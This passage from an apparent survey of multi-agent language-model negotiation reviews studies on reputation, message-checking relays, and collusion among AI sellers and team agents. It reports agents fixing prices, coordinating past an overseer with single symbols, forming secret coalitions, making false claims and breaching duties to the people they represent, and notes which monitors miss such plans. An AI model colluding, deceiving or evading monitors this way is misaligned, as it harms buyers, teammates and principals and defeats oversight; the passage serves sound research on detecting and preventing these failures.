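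Enforcing a contract doesn't help if its terms are bad. In one of the more uncertain environments, only three of nine model pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. Agents rarely added clauses for events such as a failed delivery unless the prompt told them to. Strict enforcement would have held some agents to deals that hurt them.

Penalties also can't make an agent do something it is unable to do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies replies in which an agent relies on abilities it lacks. For example, an agent with no memory between sessions might promise to hold a price until next week. The remedy is to check before signing that the agent has the tools, stock and authority to deliver.

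### Knowing whom to trust

Reputation can deter bad behavior, and it can also help others work around an agent that won't change. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested the second use in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*. Five parties negotiated 20 different projects in sequence. Each project had five issues, with four options per issue. The parties took turns proposing a complete deal, up to 15 times per project, and voted after each proposal. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's.

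One party was a saboteur with secret instructions to prevent any agreement. Every project had at least seven deals that all four honest parties could accept, so they could always succeed without the saboteur's vote. Some honest parties were told to hold out for more than their minimum.

After each project, the honest agents read the transcript and rated the others from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. They carried only these ratings into the next project. The researchers compared three ways of updating them:

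- The agent counts good and bad observations, and software computes the rating as (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), with older evidence counting for less. Three good observations and one bad one give 0.67.
- The agent scores five behaviors, such as how often the other party cast the deciding vote against a deal. The new rating is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest score.
- The agent chooses its own criteria and then uses the same 70/30 formula. A party with a rating of 0.5 and a latest score of 0.1 drops to 0.38.

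In the main setting, with two hard bargainers, the agents rated the saboteur lowest in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth project. The counting method was never the best of the three, but it was the most reliable across models.

These ratings alone didn't significantly increase agreement. Agents reached more deals only when their prompts also explained how to use the ratings when proposing and voting. The table shows results for Grok 4.1 Fast in the setting with one hard bargainer. When the ratings were real, the agents had chosen the criteria themselves.

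| Ratings | Guidance on using them | Projects with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45.5% |
| Real | No | 45.0% |
| All fixed at 0.5 | Yes | 49.0% |
| Random | Yes | 55.5% |
| Real, copied from the unguided agents | Yes | 61.5% |
| Real, formed with guidance | Yes | 68.5% |

The copied ratings are the most useful test because they contained the same information as before, yet agreement rose by 16.5 percentage points once agents had guidance. Some of this rise may come from the guidance itself, since random ratings also did better than no ratings, though that difference could be due to chance. Real ratings formed with guidance still beat random ones by 13 points.

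The failures were mostly near misses. An honest party proposed a deal that every honest party could accept, but the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected it, leaving it with three votes instead of four. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of the failed projects for Gemini 2.5 Flash agents with ratings, and in up to 48% for Grok.

The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur but had not worked out what its rejection implied. That rejection made the hard bargainer's own vote decisive, but agents recognized this in only 0.8% of these cases. Some reasoned instead that the deal would fail anyway, so their vote didn't matter. Guided agents designed deals to pass without the saboteur in 41% to 52% of the proposals examined, compared with at most 13% for agents without ratings.

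In the main setting, guidance made no significant difference for Gemini, which often mentioned its ratings but then disregarded them. The researchers focused on these two models partly because others already agreed in about 95% of projects without ratings. Some failures also occurred because the hard bargainers were told to hold out and sometimes did so for too long.

Before each vote, software could tell every agent how many rejections the deal can receive and still pass, and which party has rejected nearly every proposal so far.

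### Checking messages before delivery

Software can also stop some bad messages before they reach the other side. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a relay that sits between two agents using the Agent2Agent standard. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes the protocol as a list of message types, required fields and rules.
2. The relay checks each message against the list before delivering it.
3. If a message breaks a firm rule, the relay returns it to the sender with an error.
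4. If a message is legal but suspicious, the relay delivers it with a warning label.
5. It logs every message and every decision.

The rules for alternating offers require consecutive turn numbers and a fixed deadline. In sealed auctions, each bidder first sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its bid and reveals the bid later. The relay can check that the bid matches the fingerprint, so nobody can change a bid after seeing the others.

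These rules need careful wording. One proposed rule is that the shares the two agents request in their latest offers can't add up to more than 100%. Taken literally, this would block ordinary haggling, because once one agent asked for 70% of an item, the other couldn't ask for more than 30%. The relay should instead check that each offer is feasible by itself.

The relay also labels any offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one. Every normal concession gets this label, so it can't be used to tell a concession from a mistake.

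Albayaydh and Zhao tested the relay with two small Llama models, running 30 negotiations per condition. The agents divided 100 units each of two goods, and each agent valued one good twice as much as the other agent did. An equal split of both goods has an efficiency of 75%.

| Model | Condition | Efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 75.3% | 10.2 |
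| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal messages | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formal messages with checks | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Formal messages | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Formal messages with checks | 82.8% | 5.8 |

Formal messages helped Llama 4 Scout, but checking the messages added little or nothing to average efficiency for either model. The checks did make Llama 3.1 8B's results more consistent. Llama 4 Scout's results changed in the same direction, but by much less, and that could be chance. Agents with formal messages always reached a deal, but agents without them already did so more than 90% of the time.

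A relay has no access to private values, so it can't verify a claim like "I can't go below $55." It also can't detect manipulation in a message that follows all the rules. In a separate auction test, the winner paid the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 auctions and Llama 3.1 8B's in only one, although the right bidder won every time. The relay could enforce the payment rule but couldn't verify which bids were honest.

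For the same reason, a neutral relay can't detect a deal that loses one side money, and the proposal includes no check for one. The agent's owner knows the agent's limit and can privately check the deal against it before the agent accepts, which would have prevented losing deals like those in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Owners have other reasons to check their agents. Liu applied fixed rules to negotiation logs and found that in 48% of agreements, the agent breached at least one duty to the person it represented, such as keeping information confidential or staying within its authority.

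### Costs and trust

Each device moves the problem of trust to someone else or makes the agents pay to do without it.

| Device | Whom agents must trust | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a partner | No third party | They have to meet again, and punishing a partner hurts the punisher too |
| Shared records | Whoever collects and publishes the records | Lasting identities, less privacy, and protection against false reports |
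| Contract | Whoever interprets the terms, checks performance and collects payments | Time to negotiate, money held as security, and mistaken penalties |
| Mediator | The mediator, to follow its announced plan | Loss of control, and often disclosure of private values |
| Message checks | The relay's operator, who can read and block every message | Delay and computing costs, which Albayaydh and Zhao did not measure |

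Checks on format and feasibility are a sensible default because they require little judgment, though the operator still sees every message. An automatic contract is probably the best choice for a promise that software can verify, such as a payment or a delivery of digital goods. It works between strangers and doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish.

When performance is hard to verify, a contract needs a judge, and the judge's errors make the contract less reliable. Dealing repeatedly with the same partner may then work better, because each side can respond to quality that an outsider couldn't measure. A mediator suits agents that would rather reveal their values to one trusted party than to each other. In the trading test by Erdogan and colleagues, mediators did best when they knew those values exactly.

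## Coalitions and collusion against third parties

Collusion is cooperation among some agents that harms others whom the market or task is meant to serve, as when two sellers agree to overcharge their customers. The colluding agents bargain successfully, because they find a deal that makes them all better off and keep to it. Contracts, reputations and mediators can make such a deal hold, as they can any other.

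A measure of their joint gain therefore can't show the harm. In the earlier example, the two sellers who agreed to charge $75 gained $15 more between them, while their buyers lost $35.

Agents can use the same channel to make harmless and harmful agreements. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between language-model agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. It classifies pooling orders to meet a supplier's minimum as neutral, but proposing to fix retail prices as collusion, even if no one acts on the proposal. In one email, an agent suggested that its rivals charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade this. A classifier found misconduct in 12.6% of the emails, mostly false claims rather than collusion.

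That email proposed an explicit agreement. Sellers can also coordinate tacitly, each keeping its price high because it expects rivals to respond to a cut with their own. In a group that decides by vote, a majority may not need to hide anything, because the rules let it pass a deal that leaves the minority worse off than no deal. Closing a channel between sellers makes explicit agreement harder, but it doesn't prevent tacit coordination or an unfair vote.

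### Sellers with a private channel

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested what happens when sellers can talk among themselves. Five sellers and five buyers, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded units of metal for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In every round, each agent could post one price and trade at most one unit. Software matched bids with asking prices as in the auctions described earlier.

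In ten sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it in the next round. In ten others, the sellers couldn't message each other. The prompt told every agent to maximize its company's profit and didn't suggest colluding.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's private reasoning and rated how strongly the seller was trying to coordinate. Sellers with a channel had significantly higher ratings. They also kept their asking prices above $90 on average, and these prices became more alike as the session went on. Without a channel, asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds. The ratings were not based on the messages, but a seller that has just read four messages about prices will probably mention them in its reasoning, which may have raised its rating.

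| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% interval | $88.06 to $92.87 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |
| 95% interval | $381 to $521 | $385 to $919 |

The sellers' efforts did not clearly raise prices or profits. Trade prices were $2.81 higher with messages, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Average profit was lower with messages, but it varied so much between sessions that this could also be chance.

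Agrawal and colleagues don't report how many lots sold or how much the buyers gained. Dividing average profit by the average margin gives a rough estimate of 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. If those figures are right, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to about $410, mostly because fewer trades took place. Ten sessions per condition are too few to establish this, but the estimate shows why prices and sellers' profits are not enough to judge the harm.

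The experiment therefore shows that a channel made these sellers try harder to keep prices up. It doesn't show that they profited from it or prove that they charged more than a competitive market would allow. The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price, but supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, because every seller wants to sell and every buyer wants to buy throughout that range.

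Pressure to earn more raised prices more than the communication channel did. In some sessions, the prompt included a warning from the chief executive that sellers with poor margins would be shut down. These sellers coordinated from the start and held out for higher prices, but their total profit did not rise. They may have been partly obeying management rather than colluding, since they were also told that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades.

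Announced monitoring had the opposite effect, reducing both coordination and prices. An overseer model read the sellers' messages, and if it found clear collusion, the software limited all sellers to five characters per message. Some then tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow. The sellers faced the warning, the overseer and the character limit together, so it's unclear which of these reduced coordination and prices. When sellers faced both pressure and monitoring, prices stayed about as high as under pressure alone.

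### High prices without messages

Sellers can keep prices high without a channel. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of simple learning programs set prices repeatedly. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each price will eventually earn, given what both sellers charged last time. The researchers measured the result as

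Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>),

where π is the average profit per seller, π<sub>N</sub> is the profit in the competitive equilibrium, and π<sub>M</sub> is the profit if a monopolist set both prices. The programs reached a Δ of 70% to 90%. When one of them cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs could not remember past prices or cared little about future profits, which suggests that the threat of punishment was keeping prices high. However, the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy.

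*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pairs of GPT-4 agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in wording affected prices. A prompt that repeated the goal of long-run profit led to higher prices than one that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting a rival. Agents whose written plans were replaced with a sentence about avoiding price wars also set higher prices. The 2026 revision reports that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2.

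Sellers may therefore already collude in a market where they cannot communicate. Comparing that market with one where they can communicate measures only what the messages add, so experimenters also need a competitive benchmark to measure the full harm from collusion.

Silent coordination among sellers seems to depend heavily on their number, their patience and their access to past prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price. Three charged 36% more, four 11% and five 3%. The markup for two sellers fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the markup.

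In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four silent sellers, each based on a small, inexpensive model. Δ reached 79% when all four sellers were based on Claude and 72% when they were based on Gemini, but only 24% with DeepSeek. It was close to zero when the market had one seller each from Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Mixing models didn't always lower Δ, though. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini sellers reached 92%.

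Buyers can face high prices even when Δ is low. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and the price stayed there, above the 2.05 that a monopolist would have charged. The table shows the gains per round at three prices, calculated with Lee's demand model, if all four sellers charge the same price.

| Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain | Total |
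|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| 3.00 (stuck) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

At 3.00, the sellers earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing, and the buyers lost about 98% of their gain. Judged by profit alone, these sellers did not collude, even though the buyers were worse off than under a perfect cartel.

High prices also don't show that anyone is enforcing an agreement. In Lee's market, when three rivals charge the monopoly price, the fourth seller can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. If the rivals respond by pricing competitively from then on, it earns 0.08 in every later round. By the formula used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the price cut then doesn't pay if the seller values profit in the next round at least 54% as much as profit now. If the rivals never respond, the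 cut always pays.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether sellers respond when a rival cuts its price. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other seller's next prices with those in the original. Only one of nine prompted agents punished the cut. Most of the others used simple rules that ignored their rival. Tran and Yu also trained small models against different opponents. A model trained against a rival that copied the model's last price learned to keep its price high but never punished a cut. A model trained against a cheating rival learned to match cuts in full, but only in four of nine training runs. Both types earned nearly the full monopoly profit when they played against copies of themselves.

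Buyers overpay in either case, but the remedies differ. Hiding sellers' past prices from each other could weaken a cartel that relies on punishment, and the results of Keppo and colleagues are consistent with this. Hiding prices would do little about a seller that always adds the same markup. Telling agents not to collude may not help much either. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied sellers that can divide a market by specializing in different products. According to Lee, an instruction prohibiting collusion did not reduce it, but external enforcement did.

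### Coalitions inside a team

Agents can also collude against their own team. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, gave teams of language-model agents a shared goal, such as scheduling hospital patients or assigning software tasks, and an exact formula for scoring the result. If *F* is the team's score, the loss from collusion is

*F*(best plan) − *F*(actual plan).

Teams rarely find the best plan even when everyone is honest, so the researchers compared otherwise identical teams with and without a secret channel between two agents.

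They also measured whether the coalition did better than its teammates. An agent's regret is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of its members. If members could each have earned 1 more point and the others 4 more, the advantage is 3. Finally, a judge model read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

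| | Secret channel only | Secret channel and instructions to favor the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models colluded without any instruction to do so. This conclusion is too strong. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would show a rise by chance, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so about a third of the time. An extra channel also helps two agents coordinate honestly. In one secret conversation, an agent claimed a task that suited its skills and suggested that the two choose different tasks. Such coordination could raise the pair's advantage without hurting the team, so the test has to include the team's score.

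The judge's scores and the coalition's advantage were only weakly related across models. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, either because they failed to coordinate or because no harmful action was available. A monitor that checks only actions will miss these failed plans, which might succeed next time, and it can't distinguish collusion from a mistake. Other agents gained an advantage although their messages looked innocent, so a monitor that reads only messages will miss them.

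How much harm a coalition can do depends on its members' roles. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. The shape of the network also matters. When several agents each spread a false claim about a different colleague's availability, the others often rejected these claims if they could easily check with someone else. Monitoring the secret channel and checking claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

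### When a majority can outvote a minority

A group can harm one of its members without a secret channel. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of a language model represent three groups, each told to get the best payoff for its group. One representative made the only final offer, and all three then voted. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

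In each of 12 games, the three groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight available plans would have left all of them better off than the fallback. Copies of GPT-4.1 played each game under majority rule and under unanimity. The proposer made an opening offer, the others made counteroffers, and the proposer then made a final offer. This last step had two versions, one in which the proposer saw the messages that came with the counteroffers and one in which it didn't, so there were 24 final votes under each rule.

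Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each of those 15 left one group with less than its fallback payoff. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both benefited all three groups. The groups got their fallback payoffs in the other 22 cases, so unanimity prevented harm mostly by preventing agreement. A deal that would have benefited all three groups was always available, but the proposers put one to a final vote only twice.

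Ali then examined these missed deals in 60 simpler games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. The table shows one of them.

| Plan | Proposer | Second group | Third group | Total | Share of largest joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second group | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 | 79% |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 | 100% |
| Alternative compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 | 52% |
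| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 | 0% |

The proposer's plan has the highest total payoff, so it scores 100% on efficiency even though the second group loses 9 points. Even a total that includes everyone doesn't show this loss, so the designer has to compare each group's payoff with what it would have received without a deal.

These games required unanimity, so the second group's representative blocked the offer. It had asked for a plan that would have helped all three groups, as the representative at risk did in all 60 games. The difficulty was getting the proposer to offer such a plan. Ali ran two copies of the proposer in each game and reminded both that the offer needed three votes. Also showing one copy how many groups would gain under each plan raised the number of mutually beneficial deals to 31 of 60, compared with 6 of 60 for the other copy. The voters approved every offer that helped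 everyone, and the representative at risk rejected all 83 offers that would have harmed its group.

Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered such a plan in about 30 of 60 games. The counts only brought the proposer up to chance. Without them it did far worse, because it kept offering the plan that was best for its own group and certain to fail.

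Even with the counts, the proposer didn't seem to work out its best option. In the game shown above, a proposer that anticipated the votes would offer the alternative compromise, which gives its group 57 points rather than 51. Across the 31 successful games, the proposer chose an alternative compromise 14 times and the other side's requested plan 17 times. It may have picked any plan marked with a three. Automatically putting the request to a vote would have placed a mutually beneficial plan on the ballot in all 60 games, though Ali didn't test this rule with actual votes.

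These results come from experiments that each used one model, known payoffs and a single final offer. Requiring unanimity also gives a saboteur a veto, a drawback that these games don't include. In the negotiations over 20 projects described earlier, the honest parties could succeed without the saboteur only because a deal needed four votes out of five. Unanimity protects only those who have a vote, so requiring five sellers to agree on a price would not make their customers any safer.

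### Checking for harm to outsiders

The most important check is to record the payoff of everyone the outcome affects, including agents that never send a message. The record should list each party separately, because an average can hide one group's loss. It should also include the number of trades, because prices don't reflect deals that never happened.

The designer can then run the same market with the channel open and closed, keeping costs and values the same, and compare the outsiders' payoffs. If buyers gain $900 with the channel closed and $700 with it open, the channel costs them $200. If they would have gained $1,200 at competitive prices, they were already losing $300 with the channel closed, and closing it won't recover that money. Forcing one seller to cut its price in a copy of the market helps show whether its rivals are enforcing the high price.

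Varying who can talk to whom also helps. Agrawal and colleagues gave only sellers a channel, so their experiment doesn't show whether buyers could have protected themselves by talking to each other or by reading the sellers' messages. A designer can compare a private channel between sellers with a public one, and with one that only lets them arrange joint purchases. For each version, the designer should check messages and actions together, because agents may openly agree on a plan and never carry it out, or they may coordinate without saying anything incriminating.

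If a group decides by vote, the designer should test several thresholds and count how often a deal leaves someone below their fallback payoff and how often a mutually beneficial deal fails. Recounting recorded votes under a stricter threshold is an easy first step. In Ali's majority games, requiring unanimity would have blocked all 15 harmful deals. But agents may make different offers once they know the rule, so the designer also has to rerun the games.
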